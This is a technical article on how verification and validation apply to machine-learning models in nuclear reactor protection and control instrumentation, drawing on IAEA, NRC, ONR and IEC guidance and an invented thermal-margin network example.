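# Verifying and validating machine learning in nuclear safety instrumentation when only part of the system can be checked

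## Nuclear safety instruments, verification and validation, and machine learning

Nuclear safety instrumentation measures the condition of a nuclear plant and acts, or prompts the operators to act, when that condition becomes unsafe. It is part of the plant's instrumentation and control (I&C), which consists of the sensors, electronics, software and actuators that measure the plant's state and act on it. The protection system is the I&C system that shuts the reactor down or starts safety equipment when a measurement passes a limit. The IEC's general standard for such systems, *Nuclear power plants* (2011), allows them to use hard-wired circuits, computers or both.

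Engineers justify the software in these systems by checking it against written requirements, reading its logic and reviewing each stage of its development. This is harder with machine learning, because an algorithm fits the model to data and nobody writes its logic. An assessor can usually check part of the system, perhaps the electronics around the model or the model's behaviour in normal operation. The value of a partial check depends on where the model is in the system and what the unchecked part could do.

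### From sensor to reactor trip

A pressurised water reactor keeps its cooling water at about 155 bar so that the water stays liquid at around 300 °C. If the pressure falls too far, the water starts to boil around the fuel, and the protection system has to shut down (trip) the reactor. Suppose the limit is 130 bar.

A pressure transmitter turns the pressure into an electric current. If it covers 110 to 190 bar with a current of 4 to 20 milliamperes, each milliampere stands for 5 bar, so the normal pressure of 155 bar gives 13 mA and the limit of 130 bar gives 8 mA. During signal conditioning, a resistor turns the current into a voltage, a filter removes electrical noise, and in a digital system a converter samples the voltage and software scales the number back into bar. A comparator then checks the result against the limit and switches its output from "normal" to "trip" if the result is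 lower.

That chain is one channel. *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software, 2026), a common position of regulators and technical support bodies from nine countries, defines a channel as having a single output and ending where that output joins the outputs of other channels. Many protection systems have four channels for each measurement, and voting logic combines their outputs. Two-out-of-four logic trips the reactor when at least two channels signal a trip. A single channel that signals a trip for no reason therefore needs repair but doesn't shut down the reactor. If one channel fails to signal a trip when it should, three working channels remain. Technicians can also take one channel out for testing and run the other three on two-out-of-three logic. When the vote passes, the trip breakers open and cut the current to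 the coils that hold up the control rods, and the rods fall into the core.

An engineer can easily predict every step here, including what the comparator should do at any current between 4 and 20 mA. But some trips depend on a quantity that no sensor measures, such as the margin to the critical heat flux. This is the rate of heating at which steam blankets the fuel and the fuel's temperature jumps. The channel has to calculate the margin from pressure, temperature, flow and power. A trained model placed between the signal conditioning and the comparator could do this calculation.

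### Demands and failures

A demand is a plant event that requires the protection system to act, such as the fall in pressure above. Demands are rare, and a defect can remain in the system for years without effect. Engineers therefore state the system's reliability as a probability of failure on demand (pfd), the chance that it fails to act when a demand occurs. A pfd of 10⁻³ means one failure in a thousand demands on average.

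Failures are either random or systematic. Random failures come from hardware that ages. A solder joint, for example, cracks at a time nobody can predict, though operators can measure the average rate over many identical parts. A systematic failure follows deterministically from its cause, and by the definition of the Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software, only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the procedures or the documentation can remove it. If the scaling software contains a wrong constant, for example, every copy gives the same wrong pressure for the same current. Software doesn't wear out, so its failures are all systematic. A pfd still makes sense for software because nobody knows which plant conditions the next demand will bring, or whether they will trigger the fault.

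*Nuclear Energy Agency's Consensus Position on the Common Cause Failure*, a paper by Garcia from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), defines a fault as a defect, a failure as the loss of the ability to function within acceptance criteria, and an error as a discrepancy between a computed value and the true one. The distinction matters for trained models, which are nearly always in error by some amount. A margin estimate that is 1% too high contains an error but may not be a failure, so someone has to specify how large an error must be to count as a failure before anyone can count failures.

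Assessors worry about common-cause failure, in which one cause makes several redundant channels fail together, because it can be much more likely than several independent failures. Two-out-of-four voting fails to trip only if three or four channels fail. If each channel fails independently with probability p, the probability of this is 4p³(1−p) + p⁴, or about 4 in a million for p = 0.01. If one channel failure in twenty has a cause that disables all four, such causes alone contribute 0.05 × 0.01, or 500 in a million, which is more than a hundred times the independent part.

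According to Garcia, such failures can occur when several parts of the I&C share a systematic fault and similar inputs trigger it in all of them at the same moment. Four copies of one trained model fit that description closely because they share every parameter and, in a real transient, receive nearly the same pressures and temperatures. If the model overestimates the margin in one channel, it will very probably do so in the others, and the vote will confirm the mistake.

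### Verification and validation

The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software defines verification as confirmation that a product satisfies its specified requirements, and notes that those requirements usually come from an earlier phase. Engineers therefore verify repeatedly, checking the design against the requirements, the code against the design, and the assembled system against its specification. *Verification and validation techniques for I&C applications in Nordic NPPs* (George, Guerra and Menon, 2016) describes a software life cycle, taken from the IEC standard for the most important safety functions, in which engineers verify the outputs of each phase.

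Validation confirms that the product suits its intended use, and a system can fail it even after passing verification. For example, a written requirement might allow two seconds from low pressure to trip when the plant's accident analysis requires a trip within one second. Software that responds in 1.5 seconds would meet the requirement but be too slow for the plant, and checking the code against the requirement would not reveal that the requirement is wrong.

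The regulators hold that neither verification nor testing of the finished code is enough by itself. They ask for evidence about the product, the quality of the process that made it, and the competence of the people involved. A project that lacks the development history of its software starts testing without the evidence about process.

### What a trained model is

A trained model is a function whose parameters are set from data instead of by a programmer. It can be very simple. *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry*, published by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in September 2025, includes among such models a linear regression that predicts a plant's thermal losses from the temperature of its cooling water. Deep neural networks, which pass their inputs through many layers, are much more complex.

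For the margin calculation, a developer might choose a small neural network with pressure, temperature, flow and power as inputs. Each layer multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the products and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sums. The weights start at random. A training algorithm runs the network on examples with known answers, measures the average error (the loss) and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. It repeats this many thousands of times. The model installed in the plant is a table of weights and a short program that does the calculation. The machine-learning component consists of this model and the software that feeds it inputs and reads its output.

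A reviewer could read that short program in an afternoon and learn almost nothing about when its answer will be wrong, because its behaviour depends on the weights. The weights count as software under the Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software's definition, which includes all data that determine a system's calculations. The task force maintains that its positions still apply to machine learning, but they are harder to apply there. According to the IAEA, the complexity of deep models obscures their internal logic and limits validation to measured performance and other indirect methods. Two training runs on the same data can also produce different functions, because the weights start at random and the loss can have many local minima.

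### Training data, tuning data and test data

Developers usually divide their data into three parts, as Wu, Moloko and colleagues (2025) describe in *Uncertainty Quantification for Data-Driven Machine Learning Models in Nuclear Engineering Applications*. They use training data to fit the weights. They use "validation data" to choose the hyperparameters, which are settings that training does not change, such as the number of layers. They use test data to estimate the error on examples not used in either step. It is the test data that validate the model. Wu and colleagues, one of whom works at the NRC, remark that the validation data do not, despite their name.

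"Validation" means tuning in machine learning and fitness for use in I&C engineering, and confusing the two can do real harm in a licensing file. If a developer trains fifty candidate networks and keeps the one with the best score on the validation data, that score overstates the network's performance because it partly reflects luck on those particular examples. A supplier who reports "99% validation accuracy" may be quoting this number, and an I&C engineer may take it as evidence about the finished system. "Tuning data" is a safer name for the data used this way. Cross-validation, which trains on four fifths of the data, checks on the remaining fifth and repeats with a different fifth held out, is often used for tuning too. Nuclear engineers who write simulation codes use "validation" in a third sense, to mean measuring how accurately a model represents real physics.

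A good score on test data isn't validation in the I&C engineer's sense either. Wu and colleagues trained models on measurements from SAFARI-1, a South African research reactor, to predict the neutron flux along its fuel and control assemblies from the control-rod position and the height in the core. The predictions followed the measurements closely, and for control assemblies they did so even in an operating cycle left out of training. But the control-rod positions in the historical cycles covered only about 100 mm of a 600 mm range, and covered it unevenly. Test data from the same history have the same gap, so even a perfect score on them would not measure the models' accuracy over the other 500 mm. Validating an installed instrument would have to account for every position the rods can take in use, as well as the sensors and the response time.

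### What is in service and what is research

Most proposed applications of artificial intelligence at nuclear plants were still pilots when the IAEA published its survey in September 2025, but the survey describes some in regular use. Operators of boiling water reactors use a model to predict moisture carryover, the water that steam carries out of the reactor, when they plan core reloads and schedule operation. Too much carryover raises radiation doses and damages turbine parts. Several plants use algorithms to sort condition reports, the notes in which staff record defects, by severity. In both cases, people have time to review the output and disagree with it.

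There is less evidence of use in applications closer to the instruments. In sensor-calibration monitoring, a set of models estimates what each sensor should read, commonly from the other sensors' readings, and a lasting gap between estimate and reading suggests that the sensor is drifting. This reduces unnecessary calibrations and technicians' radiation dose. The IAEA's example comes from ETRR-2, a research reactor in Egypt. For fault diagnosis, the IAEA describes an operator-support system that developers installed on a full-scope control-room simulator rather than in a working control room. A study of crew performance on the simulator gave positive results. Models that examine ultrasonic inspection data from welds and reactor vessel heads have reached field trials.

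Gauge reading, in which an image model reads an analogue dial through a camera, would help with old instruments that have no electrical output. It is best classed as research for now; the closest application in the IAEA's survey is a suggestion that computer vision could monitor variables inside the reactor building during an emergency. Learned control is also research. Because the plant ages, the model may need retraining, and each retraining reopens the question of whether it is still fit for use.

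Protection has the fewest examples of machine learning of any category. The IAEA's catalogue contains no trained model that trips a reactor, and the regulators' 2026 common position still describes machine learning as under consideration for plants. Researchers have done plenty of work on the underlying calculations. Wu and colleagues report that the first phase of an international benchmark on predicting critical heat flux drew 47 submissions from 30 institutions. However, that benchmark concerns scientific computing, where an analyst has time to compare results, while a protection channel must respond within about a second.

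### Four kinds of partial verification

If a plant did propose the margin model for a protection channel, its assessor would probably have to work with partial verification, which covers only some components, some properties, some inputs or some of the development record. These four kinds of partial verification leave different gaps, and the same channel illustrates all four.

An assessor may be able to verify only some components. The transmitter, signal conditioning, comparator and voting logic are conventional, so the assessor can verify them by established methods even though the machine learning model remains unverified. This establishes that the reactor trips if enough channels estimate a margin below the limit, but not that the estimates are right. The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software expresses a similar reservation about type approval, in which an assessor approves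 a product before anyone has chosen a plant for it. Type approval can demonstrate only component-level properties, and the integrated system still needs testing in its own plant.

Sometimes only some of a model's properties can be verified. For example, a model might estimate the margin as the ratio of critical to actual heat flux, with a trip limit of 1.3. An analyst might prove that its output stays between 0 and 10 for every possible input. This rules out absurd values that could upset the software downstream, but it doesn't show that the output is accurate. If the true ratio is 1.1 and the model returns 2.0, the output is within the proven bounds, but the reactor stays at power when it should trip.

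*Some inputs.* Ten years of plant records taken once a second contain more than 300 million examples, but perhaps not one serious loss of coolant. A model can match every example and still be unchecked in the conditions the protection system exists to handle. The IAEA expects performance to deteriorate as inputs move away from the training data, and Wu and colleagues show that errors and uncertainty grow quickly outside the range of the examples. Unlike most software, a protection function most needs to be correct outside normal operation, so this gap is the most serious of the four for a model trained on plant history.

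A plant may buy a finished model and receive the weights without any account of the training. Regulators know this problem from pre-existing software, meaning software made outside the project's control. George and colleagues note that it is often hard to establish the reliability of the ready-made code in an operating system. The assessor can still test the model, but can't find out how many candidates the supplier discarded, which plants the data came from, or whether the test cases were among the training examples. If they were, a perfect test score may only show that the model has memorised the answers.

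## Stating what the machine-learning component must achieve

Whether a partial check is enough depends on what the model has to achieve, so developers should state this as a written claim before they choose a test or a proof. The claim should name the function, its safety class, the probability of failure on demand (pfd) it has to support, the time available to catch an error, and the consequences of failing to act and of acting wrongly. Developers who pick the method first tend to claim only what that method can show. For example, they might use a good test score to claim that the network reproduces plant records to within 1%, which is of little use to the plant's accident analysis.

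Adelard, a British safety consultancy, studied learned models for the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) in *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026). It found that developers rarely specify how a model should behave, which makes hazard analysis very difficult. Adelard recommends analysing the whole system before the model inside it. For a reactor trip, that means working back from the accident to establish how far conditions can be allowed to deteriorate, how long the breakers and rods take to act, and how large an error in the model's estimate the plant can then tolerate.

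The claim should also identify one fixed set of weights. Some models keep learning from the data they receive in operation, and anyone who installs one has to show that every possible change in its behaviour is safe. Adelard considers this probably infeasible in most cases.

### Safety class and the graded approach

A system's safety class reflects its importance to safety and determines how rigorously it must be verified. The IEC's standards sort functions into three categories. Category A functions play the main part in preventing an accident from having unacceptable consequences, category B functions support them, and category C functions play an indirect part. One IEC software standard covers category A, and another covers B and C. A reactor trip on low thermal margin belongs in category A. A screen that helps staff plan next week's power changes might belong in category C or in no category.

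Engineers call this matching of effort to importance a graded approach. ONR applies it to AI by expecting transparency and explainability in proportion to the significance of the safety claim. In its example, little depends on the AI system because it runs in parallel with conventional measures that can control the risk effectively.

The function determines the class, so the class doesn't change when a neural network replaces a formula, or when the network is called "advisory" but operators have no other information to act on.

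### The four regions

In September 2024, the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC), ONR and the NRC jointly published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*, which offers a coarser way to sort proposals, by how serious a failure would be and how much the AI does without people.

| | People decide, with the AI's help | The AI acts, with little or no human intervention |
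|---|---|---|
| Failure has little or no direct effect on safety or security | Region one | Region two |
| Failure could significantly affect safety or security | Region three | Region four |

In region three, people can check an output before they act on it. The regulators' examples are AI systems that help design or maintain safety systems. An undetected error could still reach the safety system, perhaps at several reactors at once, so the regulators ask for a robust process for verifying outputs. In region four, where the regulators put AI-optimised control and protection algorithms, the output takes effect before anyone can check it. A person might be able to repeat the calculation, but not within a reasonable time. Either the AI has to work properly or more robust equipment has to contain its failures.

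Their paper distinguishes automation, which follows rules set in advance, from autonomy, which can respond to situations that nobody programmed or anticipated. An ordinary protection system is automated. A margin network with fixed weights fits neither description well, because its arithmetic never changes but no engineer wrote the rule it follows. It is easier to classify the network by how much time there is to check its estimate. If the reactor must trip within a second, nobody can check the estimate first, so the network is in region four.

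AI in regions one and two can affect safety indirectly. CNSC, ONR and NRC give the example of a system that analyses turbine plant maintenance data and recommends which tasks to drop. If it recommends dropping too many, unnecessary turbine trips become more frequent, causing reactor trips and more demands on the protection system. Suppose demands rise from one every two years to one a year. With a pfd of 0.001, the expected interval between failed trips falls from 2,000 years to 1,000, even though the protection system is unchanged. The regulators suggest classifying such a tool by considering whether it could introduce a fault, whether it could miss an existing one, and whether people can verify its output by other means.

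The regions don't quantify risk, and the regulators state that their paper is neither a requirement nor guidance. An assessor can use the paper to decide what to ask about a proposal but has to look elsewhere for the level of evidence required.

### One network in three roles

The margin network could do three different jobs without a change to a single weight.

As an adviser, the network would show the estimated margin on a control-room screen for operators to use when they plan a change of power. They would have minutes or hours to compare the figure with a conventional calculation. This use is in region three if a wrong figure could seriously affect safety and region one if it couldn't. The evidence would cover the network's accuracy in normal operation and the crew's behaviour. CNSC, ONR and NRC warn that operators may come to assume that a usually reliable system is always right, and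 stop checking it. They suggest displays of uncertainty, alarms for questionable performance and training in recognising AI failures. An assessor could reasonably ask for simulator trials in which the network sometimes shows a wrong margin, to measure how often crews catch the error. Catching nine in ten would reduce uncorrected errors by 90%, but catching one in ten would reduce them by only 10%.

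In a control system, the same estimate would help position the control rods. The network would then influence its own future inputs, because each rod movement changes the power and temperature it reads next. Accuracy on recorded data is weak evidence about that loop, so the developer would also have to run the network with a simulated plant. A controller acts continuously and its mistakes create demands on the protection system, so the claim becomes a frequency instead of a probability per demand. If the controller pushes the plant to a trip limit once in ten years, and a separate protection system has a pfd of 0.001, this would cause one failed trip in 10,000 years. That figure holds only if the two systems fail independently. If both use the same network, an overestimate that leads the controller to raise power can also stop the protection system from tripping, and failed trips could occur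 as often as once in ten years.

Protection is the hardest role to justify. The network may go years without a demand and then have to respond correctly within a second, in conditions that rarely appear in plant records. The evidence has to cover those conditions and the response time. It also has to support a probability of failure on demand (pfd), but the three regulators state that no method currently exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component.

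### An invented protection claim

The following system and its numbers are invented. A small neural network in a large pressurised water reactor estimates the thermal margin as the ratio of critical to actual heat flux.

| Part of the claim | Invented value |
|---|---|
| Function | Trip the reactor when the ratio falls below 1.3 |
| Inputs | Pressure, inlet temperature, flow and power |
| Arrangement | Four channels, each running the same copy of the network, with two-out-of-four voting |
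| Safety class | The highest, because the function is in category A |
| Time available | One second from a change at the sensors to open trip breakers, with no human check |
| Failure to act | During a demand, the estimate is still 1.3 or more when the true ratio has fallen to 1.2 |
| Target pfd | 0.001 for the network's estimate |
| Wrong action | At most one unnecessary trip in ten years |

The gap between 1.3 and 1.2 allows for small errors that don't count as failures. If the true ratio is 1.27 and the network returns 1.31, the trip will come slightly late, which the accident analysis allows for. If the true ratio is 1.1 and the network returns 1.35, the network has failed. The remaining margin from 1.2 down to 1.0, where steam blankets the fuel, covers sensor errors, the time the rods take to fall, and uncertainty in the heat-flux data.

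The target of 0.001 does not include hardware failures. At the failure rates used in the earlier voting calculation, they add about 0.0005, which brings the pfd of the whole trip function to about 0.0015.

Each copy of the network has to meet the 0.001 target by itself. Voting among the four copies barely helps, because they will usually fail together.

The limit on unnecessary trips also requires the network to have a very low error rate, because the network produces estimates continuously. Suppose it produces one estimate a second and wrongly returns a value below 1.3 once in a million estimates. The reactor would then trip about once every million seconds, or twelve days, despite the vote.

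The claim needs both limits because a developer could meet either one by giving up the other. A network that always returned 1.0 would never miss a demand, but the reactor could never run. Subtracting 0.1 from every estimate has a similar but milder effect, making missed trips rarer but bringing normal operation closer to the limit.

### The simplest adequate technology

Once the project team has written down the claim, it can ask whether it needs a network at all. CNSC, ONR and NRC advise using technology that is as simple as possible, so that engineers can analyse how it fails and few failure types remain unknown. They add that AI may needlessly complicate a straightforward system. For the thermal margin, the obvious alternative is a fixed formula fitted to heat-flux experiments. An engineer can trace each term in it and look up the range of pressures and flows the experiments covered.

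The network's supporters would have to show what it adds. Its estimates might be more accurate than the formula's and so let the plant run at slightly higher power. That benefit is mainly commercial, and it is a weak reason to accept failures that nobody fully understands in a category A function. The regulators' example of a tolerable risk, by contrast, is an AI system that takes over hazardous work in a glove box, a sealed enclosure for handling radioactive material. The system might damage the containment, but that risk may be negligible compared with the reduction in the operators' radiation dose.

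Some developers of AI for plant operation also keep learned models out of this position. In *GURU*, Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) outline a digital twin for controlling a microreactor (a very small reactor) and keep validated physics as the safety basis. They also report that the NRC, in its 2024 assessment of gaps in its guidance, expects physics-based models in safety-significant roles.

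A network is easier to justify as the adviser on the control-room screen. No standard specifically covers such a device, so CNSC, ONR and NRC suggest a gap analysis. The plant's operating company would collect the existing standards on control rooms, software and classification, identify where they can't apply to the AI, and find a way to manage the remaining risk. Where the consequences could be most severe, the three regulators say that AI would be very challenging to justify until someone develops and demonstrates methods to verify it.

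### Regulators on autonomous operation

The role with the least human involvement is autonomous operation of the whole plant. The NRC's proposed rule of 1 May 2026, *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026), would allow for it at small reactors, which range from a few kilowatts to several tens of megawatts. The NRC states on its web page *Proposed Part 57* that applicants could include design features and operating programmes that enable off-site or autonomous operation.

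Only low-consequence designs would qualify. According to the National Law Review's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors*, an applicant would have to show that an accident would cause a dose of no more than 1 rem (10 millisieverts) at the site boundary. The reactor could hold no more than 10 tonnes of thorium, uranium and plutonium combined. The invented plant, a large pressurised water reactor, holds many times that much fuel, so it could not use this route.

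The NRC would then classify each qualifying plant as "operator-dependent" if someone has to act to keep it within the dose limit, or "operator-independent" if its design is shown to need no such action. Licensing rules for operators would be lighter at operator-independent plants. Every plant would still need a way for operators to shut the reactor down manually at once. Existing US rules forbid load following, in which a plant changes its output automatically in response to outside signals. The proposal would allow it if automatic controls, automatic protective features or a qualified person ready to intervene kept those changes from endangering the reactor. Applicants could also apply the graded approach to quality assurance, matching it to the safety significance of the equipment.

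The proposal is not yet final. The NRC invited comments on remote and autonomous operation until 15 June 2026, and an executive order sets 23 November 2026 as the deadline for the final rule. The NRC's general page on AI, *Super Intelligence* (2026), takes no position on autonomous operation. Its title reflects a separate executive order of 29 September 2026 that renamed AI technologies. In the UK, ONR (2026) ran a seven-month trial with industry on two uses of AI, but both were image-analysis tools.

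The term "operator-independent" refers to a reactor's need for people and doesn't mean that the NRC trusts a learned controller. If a reactor stays within the dose limit whatever its controller does, the claim on a learned controller can be modest. But if an applicant meets the limit only by relying on an automatic trip, and a trained model calculates the signal for that trip, the model needs a full protection claim, even at a very small reactor.

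## Applying the digital instrumentation standards to a trained model

US nuclear regulations don't explicitly address AI, but the rules for digital systems still apply to it. Muhlheim, Ramuhalli and colleagues (2023) point out in *Status Report on Regulatory Criteria Applicable to the Use of Artificial Intelligence* that AI has to run on a digital platform and must therefore meet the requirements for an I&C system. A developer who wanted to install the invented margin network would start from the same standards as for any other category A software.

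IEC 60880 is the international software standard for category A functions. In the US, IEEE 7-4.3.2 sets criteria for programmable digital devices in nuclear safety systems. IEEE 1012 lists verification and validation tasks for each stage of development, with more tasks for more critical software. All three assume that some people write a program's logic and other people can read it.

The standards' main activities apply in the usual way to the short program that does the network's arithmetic, but not to the numbers set by training. A network with four inputs, one hidden layer of 20 units and one output has 121 of these numbers, made up of 100 weights and 21 constants that are added to the sums.

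| Activity | Program and electronics | Trained numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements tracing | Carries over | Changed: the trace stops at the network as a whole |
| Design review | Carries over | Changed: reviewers can judge inputs and structure but not logic |
| Code review | Carries over | Loses its meaning |
| Structural coverage | Carries over | Loses its meaning |
| Tool qualification | Carries over | Changed: useful for tools that convert the network, much less so for training |
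| Integration testing | Carries over | Carries over |
| Configuration control | Carries over | Changed: more items to record, and no small changes |

### Tracing, review and control

In requirements tracing, engineers follow each requirement forward to the code that meets it and each piece of code back to a requirement. Tracing backwards exposes functions that nobody asked for. In the margin channel, the requirement to trip below 1.3 leads to the comparator. The requirement that the estimate must not be 0.1 too high can be traced only as far as the network, because nobody can identify which of its parameters meet it. Adelard raised the same difficulty in *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), an earlier study for the UK regulator, ONR. One of the study's open questions is how to check a specification embedded in training data. The developer can still link each requirement to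 the tests that check it.

Design review is still useful for a trained model. A reviewer may notice, for example, that the network receives the reactor's total power but not where in the core that power is concentrated. Two plant states with different margins could then have identical inputs, and the network would return the same estimate for both, no matter how much it was trained. But finding nothing wrong with the inputs and structure doesn't show that the estimates are right.

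Code review of ordinary software usually lets the reviewer explain an output and predict what the program will do in other conditions. According to ONR's 2021 study, which treats explanation and prediction separately, neither is feasible for most commercial AI products. A reviewer could calculate the margin network's output for one input by hand, with 100 multiplications, but would still not know its output for the next input.

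Tool qualification is meant for tools such as compilers, which translate a program from one form into another. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (Berard and Kreckel, 2026) notes that Chapter 14 of IEC 60880 requires protection against errors that such tools could introduce. A good compiler preserves the meaning of its input, but a training program can't, because its input is a set of examples that many different networks fit. Even a faultless training program may produce a network that overestimates the margin for inputs that fall between those examples. Tools used after training are easier to check. For example, if a converter rounds the weights to fit a smaller processor, an engineer can compare the network's outputs before and after.

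Integration testing needs almost no change for a trained model. A tester can inject 13 mA, the signal for 155 bar, where the pressure transmitter connects and compare the channel's estimate with the developer's calculation. This test would catch a channel that sends the pressure in bar to a network trained on megapascals. Timing is also easy to verify, because the network performs the same 100 multiplications for every input.

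Configuration control requires the developer to record which version of each item is installed in the plant. For a network, this includes its 121 trained numbers, the scaling of the inputs, the training data, the random starting weights and the versions of the training software. Changes are harder to manage. When a programmer corrects one function in conventional software, engineers can often show that the rest is unaffected and repeat only some of the tests. Retraining the network to correct an error at low flow may change all 121 numbers, and with them the estimates in every other condition, so the developer has to verify the whole network again.

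### Why full code coverage means so little

Structural coverage measures how much of a program the tests have run. Statement coverage counts the lines run, and branch coverage counts the outcomes reached at each decision. The pressure comparator needs two tests for full branch coverage, one on each side of its 130 bar limit. Those tests are informative because each branch carries out a written requirement to trip or not to trip. They aren't sufficient, since tests at 100 and 155 bar would miss a limit mistyped as 120.

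Apart from its loops, the network's program only decides whether to replace a unit's sum with zero, which it does if the sum is negative. A single test therefore achieves 100% coverage of lines and branches if its input gives some units a positive sum and others a negative one. A stricter criterion common in aviation requires each condition within a decision to affect the outcome independently, but it requires no further tests here because the decision has only one condition.

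Code coverage can't distinguish a trained network from an untrained one. If someone replaced the trained weights with the random numbers that training started from, the program would be unchanged and a single test would almost certainly still cover all of it, but the estimates would be worthless.

The set of units with negative sums determines which linear formula the network uses to compute its output. Each combination of positive and negative sums corresponds to a region of the input range, and the formula changes from region to region. With 20 units and four inputs, there are at most 1 + 20 + 190 + 1,140 + 4,845 = 6,196 regions, and the single test uses an input from one of them.

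A developer could count the regions that tests reach instead of the lines of code they run, and for so small a network the tests might reach most regions. This would be a better measure but still a weak one, because no requirement specifies the formula for a region, and one accurate estimate is poor evidence about the rest of the region, where the true margin may curve away from the formula's straight line. Larger networks can also have far too many regions to test. Coverage remains useful for the surrounding program, where it might show that no test has run the code that handles a failed sensor.

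### What strong verification looks like

TELEPERM XS is the reactor supplier Framatome's family of digital I&C equipment for protection systems and similar uses. Berard and Kreckel describe how its software gets from an engineer's drawing to the processor. The engineer chooses from more than 100 types of ready-made, qualified function blocks, such as adders, multipliers and switches, and connects them with signal lines. The remaining steps are automatic, and the platform allows no manual intervention in them.

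A code generator turns the diagram into a C program. A separate verifier then checks that every block, input driver and network message in the program has an exact counterpart in the diagram, and that every connection has the right source and destination. It also checks the order of the calculations. If an adder feeds a multiplier, the program must run the adder first, or the multiplier would use an old value. The verifier shares no source code with the generator, because a fault common to both could hide an error.

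Next, a compiler called CompCert translates the C program into machine code. Its developers proved mathematically that its transformations preserve the program's meaning, and proof-checking software rechecks the proof whenever someone builds the compiler from source. The proof depends on some code that it doesn't cover, known as the trusted computing base. When researchers tested several compilers on randomly generated programs, they found a bug rate orders of magnitude lower in CompCert than in ordinary compilers.

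Berard and Kreckel improved how CompCert copies blocks of memory, which TELEPERM XS programs do often as they move signals in and out. The copying was slow, and unproven code handled part of it. The new version merges neighbouring copies and replaces most of the unproven code with a proven step. In a trial with the specification of a real safety system on 82 processors, the functions that bring in signals ran 1.64 times as fast on average, and 1.90 times as fast when the code generator was also changed. Framatome still has practical and administrative work to do before the product can include the improvement. Even with a certified toolchain, Berard and Kreckel expect plants to validate the complete I&C system.

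### Which parts of a network could receive it

Although Berard and Kreckel don't discuss machine learning, much of this toolchain could work on the margin network. The network's program is a fixed sequence of multiplications, additions and comparisons. It doesn't need recursion or memory requested at run time, both of which the IEC rules exclude from the most critical functions. An engineer could draw the network as function blocks, with one multiplier for each weight. The verifier would confirm that every weight in the C program matched the drawing, and CompCert would preserve that match when compiling to machine code.

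Laboratories can also verify the hardware by conventional means, testing the processor for resistance to heat, vibration and earthquakes as they would any other. Memory faults need some attention because a single flipped bit can change a weight of 0.5, stored in the usual 32-bit format, to about 1.7 × 10³⁸. A routine check that the stored weights still add up to a known total would catch this.

Special-purpose chips are harder to assess than ordinary processors. According to ONR's 2021 study, assessors used to concentrate on source code and accept processors based on their service record. This approach becomes less satisfactory as designers move safety algorithms into the chip. A network small enough to run on an ordinary processor avoids most of this problem.

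With all this in place, an assessor could be very confident that the plant's processor computes the function that the weights define. But if that function overestimates the margin at low flow, the processor will too. In TELEPERM XS, the verified chain begins with a diagram that an engineer can compare with the plant's requirements. The network's diagram would be 100 multipliers with numbers that remain unexplained even after the translation is verified.

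### The two legs of a UK justification

In the UK, a developer has to justify safety software with two "legs" of evidence. The first, production excellence, means good practice at every stage, from the initial specification to the commissioned system. It includes design to current standards, a modern quality management system and tests of every system function. The second, independent confidence-building measures, is a separate assessment of the finished system. An independent team checks the final software, the design and production processes, and the testing programme, preferably by different methods from the developer's.

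ONR's guidance doesn't settle how the legs combine. Adelard found three possible readings:

- *Two full assessments.* Each leg shows that the software is fit for purpose and would be enough alone. Having both increases confidence because they differ.
- *A full assessment and a targeted one.* Production excellence shows fitness for purpose. The independent team knows that work and looks for problems where it seems weakest.
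- *Process and product.* Production excellence shows that the process and its documents are excellent. The independent measures show that the software is fit for purpose.

The value of two full assessments depends on how different they are. Suppose each would miss a disqualifying fault one time in ten. Both would miss it one time in a hundred if their mistakes are independent, but the figure could stay close to one in ten if both rely on the same test data. Adelard suggests it may be better to choose the differences between the assessments with knowledge of the production evidence than to leave them to chance.

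ONR's 2021 study also found gaps that clearer wording wouldn't close, in the theory that should connect a technique, such as automated code analysis, to a property of the system, such as its probability of failure on demand. For conventional software, standards committees could rely on long experience of which techniques tend to help. They have much less experience with trained models, so it is difficult to say how much confidence an assessor loses by leaving a technique out.

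### A bought-in model without its training records

The choice of reading matters most when a supplier can't provide its training records. The production leg can still cover what the plant and its contractors made, including the surrounding program, the signal conditioning and the integration tests, but it can't show how the weights were produced. ONR's guidance allows compensating activities for weaknesses in production, but these should target the specific weaknesses found, which an assessor can't identify without the records.

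The independent leg is weakened less, provided the plant has the weights, because an independent team can then run the network on data the supplier never had, test it statistically and try to prove some of its properties. However, the guidance calls for complete checking of the final software, and Adelard questions how anyone could achieve this for a model with many inputs. Four plant measurements are manageable compared with a camera image, since even a small one of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs.

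If the legs are two full assessments, the missing records leave the plant with only the independent one, which can still show fitness for purpose. If one leg covers process and the other covers product, the evidence about process is missing, but the independent team had to show fitness anyway. The plant is worst off if the independent measures are only a targeted supplement, because the missing records were supposed to show fitness. The UK approach requires both legs, so good independent results can't simply replace production evidence on any of these readings.

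Missing records can also conceal a common-cause failure. *Considerations regarding the Use of Computer Vision Machine Learning* (Al Rashdan, Shaffer and colleagues, 2021) warns that developers often train image models on open-source datasets whose overlap may be impossible to determine. If a plant buys gauge-reading models from two suppliers so that one can check the other, both might misread the same dial because they were trained on the same images. Overlap between training and test datasets can also inflate test scores.

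US buyers can use a process called commercial-grade dedication to accept products made outside a nuclear quality programme. The buyer identifies the characteristics that matter for safety and confirms them through tests, a survey of the supplier, inspection during manufacture, or the product's record in service. If a finished model has no training records, the buyer has to rely mainly on tests. It is too late to inspect the training, a survey would show only how the supplier works now, and a service record counts only if it comes from the same weights used in similar conditions.

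Restricting such a model to its training conditions is also difficult. The American Nuclear Society's *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* reports that participants in a Nuclear Energy Agency exercise recommended traceable data, independent data verification and tight boundaries that keep an AI application within its training conditions. A plant that doesn't know the training conditions can't set those boundaries. It could instead set them around the conditions covered by its own test data, and make no claims about the model's performance outside them.

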